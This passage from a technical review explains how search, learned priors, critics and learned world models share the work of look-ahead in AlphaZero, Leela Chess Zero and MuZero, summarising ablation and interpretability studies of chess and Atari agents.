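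The result fits the view that foresight can move between search and the networks without loss of strength, but it has limits. The 9×9 board is small enough that Jones's best agents learned to play it perfectly in under three hours on one graphics card. Elo also averages over whole games, so two agents with equal ratings may fail in different positions. If the rules changed after training, the agent that relied more on search would adapt better, as the three-step search did in the first example. Most of the training data came from games played with 64-node searches, so much of what the networks stored was originally produced by search.

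Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that the critic is most accurate on the positions that take a conventional search longest to solve. They trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and compared the critic's values with exact answers from a solver. The errors were smallest on the most frequent positions, which are mostly openings and are slow to search because so much of the game lies ahead. The critic was less accurate on late positions, which are easier to solve by search.

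This division of labour appears to have failed in two other games, checkers and Oware (an African board game in which players capture seeds), where the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones. In Oware, the large networks had become better at judging nearly finished games and worse at judging openings. The improvement helped little because search can already try every continuation of a nearly finished game, but search could not easily make up for the lost accuracy in openings. Neumann and Gros consider this a likely cause of the weaker play but haven't established it.

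They also argue that the value output is the main influence on AlphaZero's moves and the prior is secondary. With a random value output, they say, the program would play almost at random, while a uniform prior would only somewhat weaken it. They present this as an illustration rather than a measurement. Their argument fits large simulation budgets, where the prior's term in the PUCT rule fades. At 25 simulations in the example above, however, the prior determined the move.

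### Search as a correction to the prior

Engineers designed the PUCT rule by hand, loosely following earlier work on how to explore uncertain options. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. Let y be a set of probabilities over the moves in a position. The problem is to find the y that maximises

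Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The sum is the value the program would expect if it chose moves with probabilities y. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(a) log(P(a) / y(a)), which measures how far y has moved from the prior P. It is 0 when the two are equal, and it grows without limit if y drops a move to which the prior gives some probability. The number λ sets the price of departing from the prior:

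λ = c√N / (k + N)

N is the number of simulations so far and k is the number of legal moves. Once N is much larger than k, λ falls roughly as 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of simulations roughly halves λ.

The connection with PUCT takes only a few lines. Let y(a) be the move's share of visits, with one extra visit added for every move to avoid dividing by zero:

y(a) = (1 + N(a)) / (k + N)

Substituting this into the PUCT rule turns the score into

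Q(a) + λ · P(a) / y(a)

This is also the slope of the objective, the rate at which it rises as y(a) increases. So each simulation goes to the move where another visit looks most useful, and the visit shares drift towards the best y. At that point all the slopes are equal. Calling their common value α and rearranging gives the exact solution:

y(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. A program can compute this solution and sample from it, or follow the slope one visit at a time as AlphaZero does. *Provably Efficient Long-Horizon Exploration in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) calls these the direct and the empirical decision rule. It adds that a different measure of distance from the prior, the Hellinger divergence, leads to the selection rule of older tree searches.

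In the two-move example, the visit counts lag behind the exact solution. After 28 simulations, A has 27 visits and B has one, but the exact solution for the same Q values already puts about 60 per cent on B. After 50 simulations, B has 46 per cent of the visits and 68 per cent under the exact solution. After 800, both figures are 92 per cent. From the 28th simulation on, the tree contains the information needed to choose B, but the visit counts take longer to reflect it.

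To test whether this delay matters, Grill and colleagues changed a scaled-down version of MuZero, which uses the same search as AlphaZero, to act, search and learn with the exact solution. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, which has up to 18 actions, the changed version did much better with 5 simulations per move. The two versions were comparable from about 24 simulations, and the changed one was only slightly better with 50. The team had tuned the settings for the original version, so the comparison doesn't favour the new one. With 5 simulations, most of the improvement came from using the exact solution as the training target. This agrees with the example, where after 25 simulations with B still unvisited, the formula gives B a target of about 3.5 per cent instead of zero, so training doesn't erase the move.

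The formula combines the prior with Q, which contains what the critic and the tree have contributed, and the search budget determines their relative weight. The same trained program therefore relies mostly on the prior's stored preferences when it has little time and mostly on evaluated consequences when it has a lot. Any estimate of how much of AlphaZero's foresight lies in the prior holds only for a particular search budget.

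Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, built a search directly on this result. It allocates simulations in proportion to the prior, then works back from the leaves, computing the exact solution at every position. Because this allocation is fixed in advance, the search can't redirect simulations towards promising moves, but it can evaluate many positions at once. Frankston and Howard report that it often runs more than 40 times faster on a single position. In Connect Four, Dots and Boxes and Othello, networks trained with it matched conventionally trained ones in about a third of the time.

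Their paper includes a tiny game that shows what search can do alone. Going left ends the game with a score of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, between −3 and 2. The prior treats all moves as equally good and the critic returns 0 for both undecided positions, so neither contains any information about the game. Under random play, "right" is worth −0.5 on average, so left looks better. With 1,003 simulations, the search finds the better second move, values "right" at about 1.98 and gives "right" 98.4 per cent of the final probability. All the foresight in that choice comes from the rules and the search. This works because the game lasts two moves at most and every line reaches a real result, whereas searches from a chess opening hardly ever reach the end of the game.

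### Whether the whole system pursues the result

Writers on AI alignment disagree about whether AlphaZero as a whole optimises for winning. Some argue that it plainly does, because it has a simulator of the game, expands a tree of continuations towards final positions, and scores those positions by a fixed rule for wins and losses. On this view, a system that plans this way is optimising for the result however engineers trained or tuned it, even if the policy network alone is a collection of learned responses.

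Others reply that this describes a search in which every leaf is scored with the actual reward. AlphaZero instead scores most leaves with its critic's prediction, which is learned from past results. The program picks moves that lead to high predictions, and it would keep picking them even if the predictions no longer matched the results.

Both sides agree on the mechanism but disagree about how much the explicit reward guides play. Its influence changes over the course of a game. If someone reversed the rules after training, so that checkmate lost the game, and left the network unchanged, many simulations near the end would reach real results. With enough of them, the program would start avoiding checkmate, even though its prior would still favour the old winning moves. In the opening, almost no simulation would reach a result, and the program would steer towards positions that used to be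 good. So AlphaZero pursues the actual result where its search can reach the end of the game and the predicted result everywhere else. Under the rules it trained on, the two usually agree, because the critic learned from real results. They differ where the critic is wrong, as it is in some positions that opponents of Go programs have learned to set up.

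## Look-ahead inside the move-choosing network of Leela Chess Zero

AlphaZero's policy prior learns by imitating searches, but we can't tell from this how the network produces the prior in a single pass. It might recognise the type of position and output the move that search usually preferred there. Or it might work out some of the coming moves itself, in which case the prior would not be short-sighted even without the search and the critic.

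In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for far-sighted planning inside a network from Leela Chess Zero. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters, and it was trained on searches guided by an earlier Leela network. A Lichess program that used only the policy output of a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600.

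The network keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates these lists. Within a layer, 24 attention heads first move information between squares, and a feed-forward step then processes each square separately. The network scores a move using only the final lists for the squares where the piece starts and lands. This design lets researchers examine what information the network stores at a given square in a given layer.

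### Positions that are hard to judge at a glance

Look-ahead is easiest to detect where simple rules of thumb fail. Jenner's team started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line. They discarded any puzzle in which a much weaker network assigned a probability above 10 per cent to one of the player's correct moves, and any in which Leela assigned less than 50 per cent to one of them. They also required the opponent's first reply to be fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

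In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. (In this section, each player's turn counts as one move, so the rook move is the third.)

The filter selects puzzles where look-ahead is likely to matter, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary positions. It also favours sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before filtering.

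### Patching, ablation and probing

Activation patching compares two nearly identical positions. Jenner and colleagues change one detail of a puzzle, for example by adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer works. They run the network on the altered position and save its activations. Then they run it on the original position, but replace the activations of one square at one layer with the saved ones. If the winning move loses much of its probability, the choice depended on information held at that square. They picked alterations that strongly affected Leela's output but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that the test would target whatever Leela computes beyond simple patterns.

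They measured the effect in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the winning move. Patching the square where the third move lands, at layer 10, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. In each puzzle, the team also found the most important of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square. Patching that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

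The important square also changes from layer to layer. In the early layers it is the altered square, the only place where the two inputs differ. In the middle layers the third move's landing square becomes important, and in the last layers the first move's landing square matters most. Information about the third move therefore seems to travel to the first move's landing square, where the network scores the first move.

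Attention ablation tests such a route by blocking it. Each attention head has a 64-by-64 table that determines how much information each square takes from every other square, and the researchers set chosen entries to zero. One head, L12H12, stood out in the patching tests. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, its largest entry was the one carrying information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Zeroing that entry, one of about 1.5 million in the whole network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of that size would take a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or lower. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, either because the information has other routes or because the choice did not depend on it. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect than zeroing this one.

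The team ran a second ablation to study what comes after the third move. They identified 78 heads whose tables resemble the legal moves of knights, bishops or rooks. In puzzles with longer lines, they blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square through the heads that matched the piece arriving there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network uses these heads to compute what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

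The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict where the third move would land from the network's activations and the landing square of the first move. It was right 92 per cent of the time. A probe trained on a network with random weights reached only 15 per cent, so most of the accuracy came from what the trained network had learned. The patching and ablation results also show that the network uses this information, since changing it changes the network's choice of move.

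The square of the second move, the opponent's reply, had no comparable effect, although a step-by-step simulation of the line would have to include that reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter. The effects were generally weaker when the first two moves landed on different squares. In those puzzles, zeroing the single entry in L12H12 did less than zeroing all the others, so the evidence for this route comes mainly from sacrifices.

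### Longer lines and competing moves

The third move is only the player's second turn. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves, using about 2,200 seven-move puzzles for the longest lines. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected the network's choice in most groups of puzzles. For the seventh move, which is the player's fourth turn, the probe's accuracy was low but above that of a probe on a random network, and Cruz places the network's limit at about this distance. A tree search can extend its line by running more simulations, but a single pass through the network always has the same 15 layers.

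How well the network looks ahead also depends on where the moves in a line land. Head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the player's first move landed and the player then moves to a different square. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. L12H12 responds to the capture pattern whether it occurs at the start of the line or two moves later, and it matters more in lines that end in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, appears to do a similar job in lines that don't.

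Cruz also tested whether the network takes more than one line into account, which the earlier study had left open. He selected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each with a probability of around one half. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This would be expected if a first move's score depends partly on what follows it.

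This evidence does not settle whether the network plans, and Cruz says he cannot definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network could learn "a knight sacrifice near the king, with a rook able to reach the open file" as a single pattern, and its output would also depend on the square where the rook lands. The network reuses one head at different points in a line, which is evidence against a separate memorised pattern for each case. But nobody has shown that the network constructs the position after each move in turn and compares the results, as a tree search does.

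Most positions are new to the network, so training may have stored a general way of finding certain kinds of continuation, which the network applies during the forward pass. If so, the network computes some of its foresight when it chooses a move, even though no search is running.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer and stronger Leela network called BT4. They approximated its layers with thousands of simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "an opposing rook defends this square". Switching features off let them trace which ones raised or lowered the probability of a particular move.

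They then compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two top-ranked moves in a position. On average, only 7.05 per cent of the features in either set belonged to both. The overlap fell to 1.63 per cent in positions where one move was clearly ahead. BT4 therefore seems to process competing moves in parallel along largely separate pathways, whereas tree search shifts computation between moves as results come in. Lin and colleagues also report recovering a look-ahead chain like the one in the earlier work, but they give only one worked example and tested only this network.

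In their main case, White's queen can give checkmate at once by capturing on h7. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent, below the 35.8 per cent it gave a pawn capture. When the team removed White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7 per cent. Switching off only the feature that registers this pawn raised it to 90.6 per cent. They attribute the mistake to the network giving too much weight to defence.

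### Solutions that disappear before the output

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026) studied the same network as Jenner's team and found thousands of cases similar to this preference for defence in one position. They used the logit lens, which shows what the network would play if it stopped early. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero and pass the intermediate activations to the part of the network that scores moves.

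In one puzzle, the winning knight sacrifice first reaches the top at layer 6. A losing queen check overtakes it at layers 9 and 10, and a rook move does so at layer 12. The sacrifice then recovers and ends with 87.5 per cent at the output. Playing strength rises over the same course, from 993 Elo at layer 5 to 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the whole network. (The count starts at 0, so layer 14 is the last.)

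In other puzzles, the correct first move ranks highest at some layer but not at the output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. With nearly the same filter as the earlier study, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solves. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if the network could follow the winning line after the correct first move, giving more than 50 per cent probability to each of the player's later moves.

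Of the puzzles with forgotten solutions, 87.3 per cent involve a sacrifice and 76.9 per cent begin with a check, yet in 68.3 per cent the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the solution was ranked first after the final layer's attention step, and only the last feed-forward step displaced it. This timing counts against the idea that the network generally never worked out these solutions. In some puzzles it may not have, since one of the many intermediate layers could rank the right move first by luck, or because early layers tend to favour captures.

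Sandmann and colleagues also repeated the three look-ahead tests. Patching showed the same movement of information from the third move's square to the first move's, though the effects were somewhat smaller. Zeroing the single entry in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles.

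These tests show that look-ahead is present and affects the probability of the right move, but not that it made that move the top choice. To test this, the team took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the solution was the top choice at layer 13. Cutting the one entry in L12H12 displaced the solution from the top in 29.9 per cent of them, compared with 9.8 per cent when they cut all the head's other entries. Cutting the corresponding entry in a second head as well raised the 29.9 per cent to 44.4 per cent. These two figures are lower bounds because information can take other routes. Look-ahead therefore produces a substantial share of these solutions, but some of the others may come from a simpler preference for forcing moves.

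Forgotten puzzles also make it harder to predict behaviour from probes. Someone who read the winning line from the middle layers would correctly conclude that the network had found it, but would predict the wrong move because the network ends up choosing a different one.

### Steering against safe play

To find out why the network drops the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's preferred moves would change king safety, threats and other scores from an old version of Stockfish. Early and middle layers favour attacking moves. Later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

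The team then tested whether this shift causes the forgetting. They calculated a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way at layer 13. They chose the strength of the push using a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, where the push raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.5 per cent, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 newly missed. The same setting recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. Pushes in random directions helped far less.

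Part of this gain may have little to do with forgotten solutions. With the push, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the ordinary set that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward sacrifices and attacks, so a more aggressive network should do better on them whether or not it had already found the answer. A test with a similar push much earlier, at layer 2, supports the team's explanation more specifically. The intermediate layers' probabilities for the recovered solutions changed little, and about three quarters of the gain appeared in the final layer, so the push seems to work largely by weakening the final layer's override.

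Sandmann and colleagues don't have a detailed account of how the network implements its preference for safe play. They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but ran the steering and ablation tests on only one. The final layer still adds almost 600 Elo points when the network plays without search.

### What the critic and the search add

The policy and value outputs share all 15 layers, but in 97.0 per cent of these puzzles the value output scores the position after the correct move higher than the one after the policy's top move. A one-step player that scores every move, like the searchless chess network described earlier, would therefore usually rank the correct move above the policy's choice, though it might rank a third move higher still.

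However, the critic's estimate of the player's winning chance averages only 21.6 per cent in the puzzle position itself, and rises to 75.6 per cent after the correct move. The two figures are consistent because the critic learned to predict the results of play, and the policy gives the winning move an average probability of only about 17 per cent. Sandmann and colleagues checked this with the Bellman equation by averaging the critic's estimates after all legal moves, weighted by the policy's probabilities. They got 23.0 per cent, close to the direct estimate. As in the earlier example of a good move with a low prior, the critic can help only once another part of the system has it evaluate the position after that move.

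The team ran Leela's self-play search on every forgotten puzzle to see what target the training procedure would have set for the policy. On average, the search gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the correct move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. The policy's median probability for it was 15.9 per cent. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the solution. The positions probably never came up in training, so the network probably learned a preference that is right in most games and applies it to these puzzles, where it is wrong.

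In normal play, the low prior also delays the search's first visits to the solution move, so finding it takes more computation. To measure the effect, Sandmann and colleagues compared the ordinary program with an otherwise identical one that takes its prior from layer 13. The table gives the share of puzzles in which each program plays the correct first move.

| Search budget (nodes) | Forgotten puzzles, normal prior | Forgotten puzzles, layer-13 prior | Solved puzzles, layer-13 prior |
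|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

With a budget of one node, the program plays the policy's top move. The normal prior then solves none of the forgotten puzzles and all the solved ones, because the researchers sorted the puzzles that way. With eight nodes, the normal program recovers more than half of the forgotten solutions, but it needs about 32 to do as well as the layer-13 version does with eight. On the solved puzzles, the normal program stays at 99.98 per cent or higher, and the final layer's advantage shrinks from 23 points with one node to less than 2 with eight. In these tactical positions, even a small search provides most of the final layer's benefit and corrects most of its mistakes, whereas a program that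 plays from the network alone has no way to correct them.

The correction depends on the critic. In 49 forgotten puzzles, the self-play search did not give the most visits to the move that Stockfish confirmed as winning. In most of these, the critic rated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search gave that move few visits.

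## MuZero: planning with a model the system has learned

AlphaZero and Leela search using the exact rules of their games, which engineers program in. MuZero has to learn what follows from an action, so its world model is another place where training can store information about the future, and another source of error. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, by Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three board games and beat the strongest earlier learning system in 42 of 57 Atari games, where its input is the screen image.

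### Three functions and one loss

MuZero's network consists of three functions. The encoder h turns recent observations into a hidden state s₀, a block of numbers that stands for the present situation. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action a, and returns a predicted reward r and the next hidden state. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a prior p and a value v, as AlphaZero's network does:

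s₀ = h(observations)

rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ)

The program runs the encoder once per decision. The tree search then works almost as in AlphaZero, except that each new node holds a hidden state that the dynamics function g produces, and the backup adds the predicted rewards along the path to the value at the leaf.

AlphaZero uses the rules to find the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero checks legality only at the root, which is the real position. Deeper in the tree its search can consider illegal moves, but the prior soon learns to avoid them because they never occur in the training games. The search can also continue past checkmate, where the network has learned to keep predicting the same result. This changes the earlier answer about what the whole system pursues, because AlphaZero's search uses real results when it reaches the end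 of a game, whereas MuZero's always uses predicted ones. If someone reversed the rules so that delivering checkmate lost the game, MuZero would keep playing towards checkmate until further training corrected its networks.

To train the network, MuZero takes a stretch of a stored game, encodes the observation at its start, and applies g to the next five actions that it really took. It compares its predictions at every step with what happened:

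loss = Σ (policy error + value error, for k = 0 to 5) + Σ (reward error, for k = 1 to 5) + c‖θ‖²

The last term again discourages large parameters. The reward target is the reward that the program received, and the policy target is the share of visits that each action received in the search at that step. In board games the value target is the final result. Atari games can last half an hour, so there the target combines the next ten rewards with ν, the value that the search computed ten steps later:

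z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γ⁹u₁₀ + γ¹⁰ν

No term in the loss compares a hidden state with a screen or a board. The prediction errors pass back through every application of g to the encoder, and training adjusts all three functions together to make the predicted rewards, values and policies accurate. The Atari input contains about 1.2 million numbers and the hidden state 9,216, so the encoder must discard much of the input. The loss does not require it to keep the colour of the background or a decoration that never affects the score. The hidden state after five applications of g also need not equal the one that h would produce from the real screen five steps later, as long as both lead to the same predictions. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) treats this indirect way of learning the dynamics as a defining feature of MuZero-style methods, and studies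 them in linear control problems, which are simple enough for proofs.

Training unrolls the model for only five steps, but the predicted values account for rewards much further ahead. With the Atari discount factor of 0.997, a reward 230 steps away still counts for about half its full amount. Most of the long-range information therefore has to come from the value predictions, and g has to produce hidden states from which f can predict those values.

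### Value equivalence

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this way of learning a model a formal basis. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state. A model's Bellman update for a state is the expected reward plus the discounted expected v of the next state, when π chooses the action:

r(s, π) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π) v(s′)

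Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update in every state, for every policy and function in those sets. They may differ in every other respect, including which next state they predict.

Suppose an action earns nothing now and leads with equal probability to a red room worth 6 or a blue room worth 12. The rooms are worth 9 on average, so with γ = 0.9 the update gives the action a value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A model in which the action always leads to an invented state worth 9 gives the same value, so it works as well as the true model for evaluating this action under the current policy.

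The model may fail for another policy. Suppose a new policy would earn 4 from the red room and 20 from the blue one, so the action is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 under that policy. The agent has never followed this policy, so nothing in its training determines what the policy would earn from the invented state. If the model happens to predict 7, the planner computes 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 and rejects a policy better than the agent's own.

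The equivalence therefore depends on which policies and functions the sets contain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the class of equivalent models shrinks as the sets grow, until only the true model remains. Small sets let a simple model qualify but guarantee little about other behaviour. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) drops the set of functions and requires only that the model give the correct value function for every policy in the set. To guarantee optimal planning, that set must contain all deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. The paper also shows that a simplified form of MuZero's loss is an upper limit on the error in proper value equivalence. However, MuZero's data come from its own past policies, which are a tiny part of the set needed to guarantee optimal planning.

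### Where the search does its work

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues), the removal study described near the start, switches MuZero's search on and off separately for each of its three uses: computing policy targets, generating training data and choosing actions at test time.

The team tested MuZero on eight tasks. Ms. Pacman and Hero are Atari games, and Minipacman is a small version of Ms. Pacman with randomly generated mazes. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The team also used Go on a 9×9 board and three simulated control problems, which were swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), making a two-dimensional cheetah run, and making a humanoid stand up. Full MuZero performed well on all eight tasks, solving 97 per cent of the Sokoban puzzles and winning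 72 per cent of its Go games against a program of strong amateur level.

The weakest version looked one step ahead to compute its policy targets, trained its model to predict one step, and sampled its actions from the prior. Its median strength was 46.7 per cent, on a scale where 0 is an untrained network and 100 is full MuZero. The table lists the versions in between, none of which searched at test time.

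| Task | Search for targets only | Search for data only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

In six of the eight tasks, a prior that has learned from searches plays at 88 per cent of full strength or better without searching. By the end of training, most of the foresight in those tasks is in the prior, which learned it from search. Schrittwieser and colleagues had seen the same thing in Atari, where the finished MuZero played well using only its policy output.

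Go and Acrobot are the exceptions. Removing search at test time cut the share of Go games won from 72 to 40 per cent and the Acrobot score from 620 to 203. As with AlphaGo Zero's raw network, these losses overstate what look-ahead contributes, because removing the search also removes the critic.

The two kinds of training search also fail in different environments. In Sokoban, the agent learned nothing from good data with one-step targets. In Acrobot, where rewards are rare, an agent that used search only for its targets never learned to obtain any. Hamrick and colleagues trace part of the Acrobot failure to a poor model. When they added a loss that trained the model to reconstruct observations from its hidden states, that agent began to obtain rewards. The extra loss also sped up early learning in most of the tasks where they tried it, but otherwise changed little.

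In a more drastic test on Ms. Pacman, Schrittwieser and colleagues kept the network size and amount of training the same but replaced MuZero's objective with Q-learning, which learns action-values from experience without search. The agent learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze also uses search to learn more from old data. It repeats the search on stored games with the latest network and trains on the new results. With 200 million frames of experience per game, its median Atari score was 731 per cent of a human tester's, compared with 431 per cent for the best earlier system.

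### Shallow trees are usually enough

Hamrick and colleagues tested whether deeper searches train a better prior. They limited the depth of the training search to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps, kept the number of simulations constant, and measured how well the resulting prior played without search. In most tasks, depth made little difference. Deeper trees helped overall in Acrobot, Ms. Pacman, Sokoban and Go, and the relation was strongest in Go, but even in Sokoban and Go a depth of two gave reasonable results. In Minipacman, deeper trees made the prior play worse.

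The critic makes this possible because the values it gives the leaves of a two-step search already account for rewards far in the future. Training repeats the search many thousands of times, so each round only has to improve slightly on the stored estimates, much as the reward of 10 in the opening example moved back one step per trip.

The number of simulations mattered more than search depth. Priors generally became stronger with more simulations during training, although in many tasks too many made them worse. In Ms. Pacman, the agent learned well from searches of only two simulations.

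### Breadth-first search and the limits of the critic

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the tree search in trained agents with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignores the prior, passes the highest value it finds back to the root instead of an average, and plays the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed with any amount of search. It collapsed in the same way when the search ran on the true simulator, so errors in the learned model can't be the reason. With the simulator supplying the transitions, the search relied on only one learned part, the critic.

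Sokoban has up to five actions per state, so five simulations evaluate each action once, and the program picks the action with the best score. This is the one-step player described at the beginning, now with a learned critic, and it did much worse than the prior alone. Hamrick and colleagues infer that the critic is unreliable after actions to which the prior assigns low probability. The agent rarely takes those actions in training, so the critic learns little about where they lead.

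Choosing the action with the highest score makes such errors especially harmful. Suppose the prior's favourite action is worth 0.8 and the critic scores it correctly because the resulting state is familiar from training. The four other actions are worth 0.5 each, and the critic's score for each is equally likely to be 0.4 too high or 0.4 too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 1 − (½)⁴ chance, or about 94 per cent, that at least one of these four scores 0.9 and the one-step player chooses wrongly. Following the prior alone, with no evaluation, would give the right action. A deeper breadth-first search only adds more unfamiliar states to the comparison. MuZero's usual search suffers less because it gives unlikely actions few visits and averages the values it finds.

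The searchless chess transformer did well with the same kind of one-step choice. Its training data contained a Stockfish score for every legal move, including the terrible ones, so its critic had learned what bad moves lead to. Leela's critic also played strong one-step chess, so self-play alone doesn't always produce the failure. But the MuZero result limits what the relocation question can establish. A critic may contain much foresight about the states that its own policy reaches and almost none about the states next to them. A myopic actor that uses such a critic without the prior will play badly, in a way that neither "short-sighted" nor "far-sighted" usefully describes.

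The same weakness appeared when the team trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Search with the true simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes. Even so, performance levelled off far below that of an agent trained directly on the new mazes, and it also fell when searches were very large.

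### How far the learned model can be trusted

*What model does MuZero learn?*, by He, Moerland and colleagues, tests the model more directly. The team trained 30 agents each in Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft), and 20 in the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, the kind MuZero was designed for. The team then used the learned model to predict the total reward of a sequence of actions and compared the prediction with the actual total.

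The model's one-step predictions were nearly perfect for sequences that the agent's own policy would produce, but the error grew steadily with sequence length, even within the 5 or 10 steps over which the model was unrolled in training. MuZero's model therefore does not meet the strict definition of value equivalence, even for the policy that collected its data.

The error also grew with distance from the agent's own behaviour. For a sample of states, He and colleagues listed every possible action sequence of a fixed length (eight actions in Cart Pole, four in the other two environments) and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. Predictions were worse for less likely sequences, and this pattern seemed to become clearer with more training. They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate policies from another. Every model was most accurate for the policy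 from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were badly wrong about the better policies the same agents learned later, as in the example of the two rooms. A deeper search can't find a better policy if the model predicts a low return for it.

To see how much this harms planning, the team replaced the critic's leaf estimates with estimates from playing random actions inside the model. With a uniform prior as well, the search depended only on the learned model. This search worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though far less well than the same search on the true model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

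He and colleagues also tested whether the prior keeps the search where the model is accurate, by measuring the model's errors in Cart Pole along the lines that the search explored. The errors were smaller with the learned prior than with the uniform one. In AlphaZero, the prior saves computation by directing the search to promising moves. In MuZero, it also makes up for gaps in what the model has learned, and the breadth-first result suggests that it does the same for the critic. However, the prior also keeps the search close to what the agent already does, so the search is less likely to discover something better.

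MuZero's learned models seem to be more reliable for board games than for Atari. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it performed about as well as AlphaZero's search, which uses the game's true rules. In Atari, more search helped only up to about 100 simulations.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined MuZero's hidden states by training it together with a decoder, a network that turns those states back into pictures of the board or screen. They tested it on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. In the two board games, the decoded positions stayed close to the real ones over whole games, with some blurred or misplaced stones after long unrolling. In the Atari games, the decoded screens stayed close for about five steps, the length used in training, and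 then drifted, losing small moving objects first. In Breakout, the decoder could not recover the ball even from states that came straight from the encoder.

In Breakout, the agent scored 359 points even though the decoded pictures lost the ball, close to the 383 of an agent trained without a decoder. Either the hidden state held the ball's position in a form that the decoder didn't pick up, or the agent managed without it. The pictures therefore don't show everything the model represents. They may also overstate how much visual detail an ordinary MuZero keeps, because the decoder's loss pushes the hidden states to preserve detail that could otherwise be discarded. Guei and colleagues conclude that planning largely corrects the model's errors, but that very large search trees still weaken play.

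### Why the studies differ on search at test time

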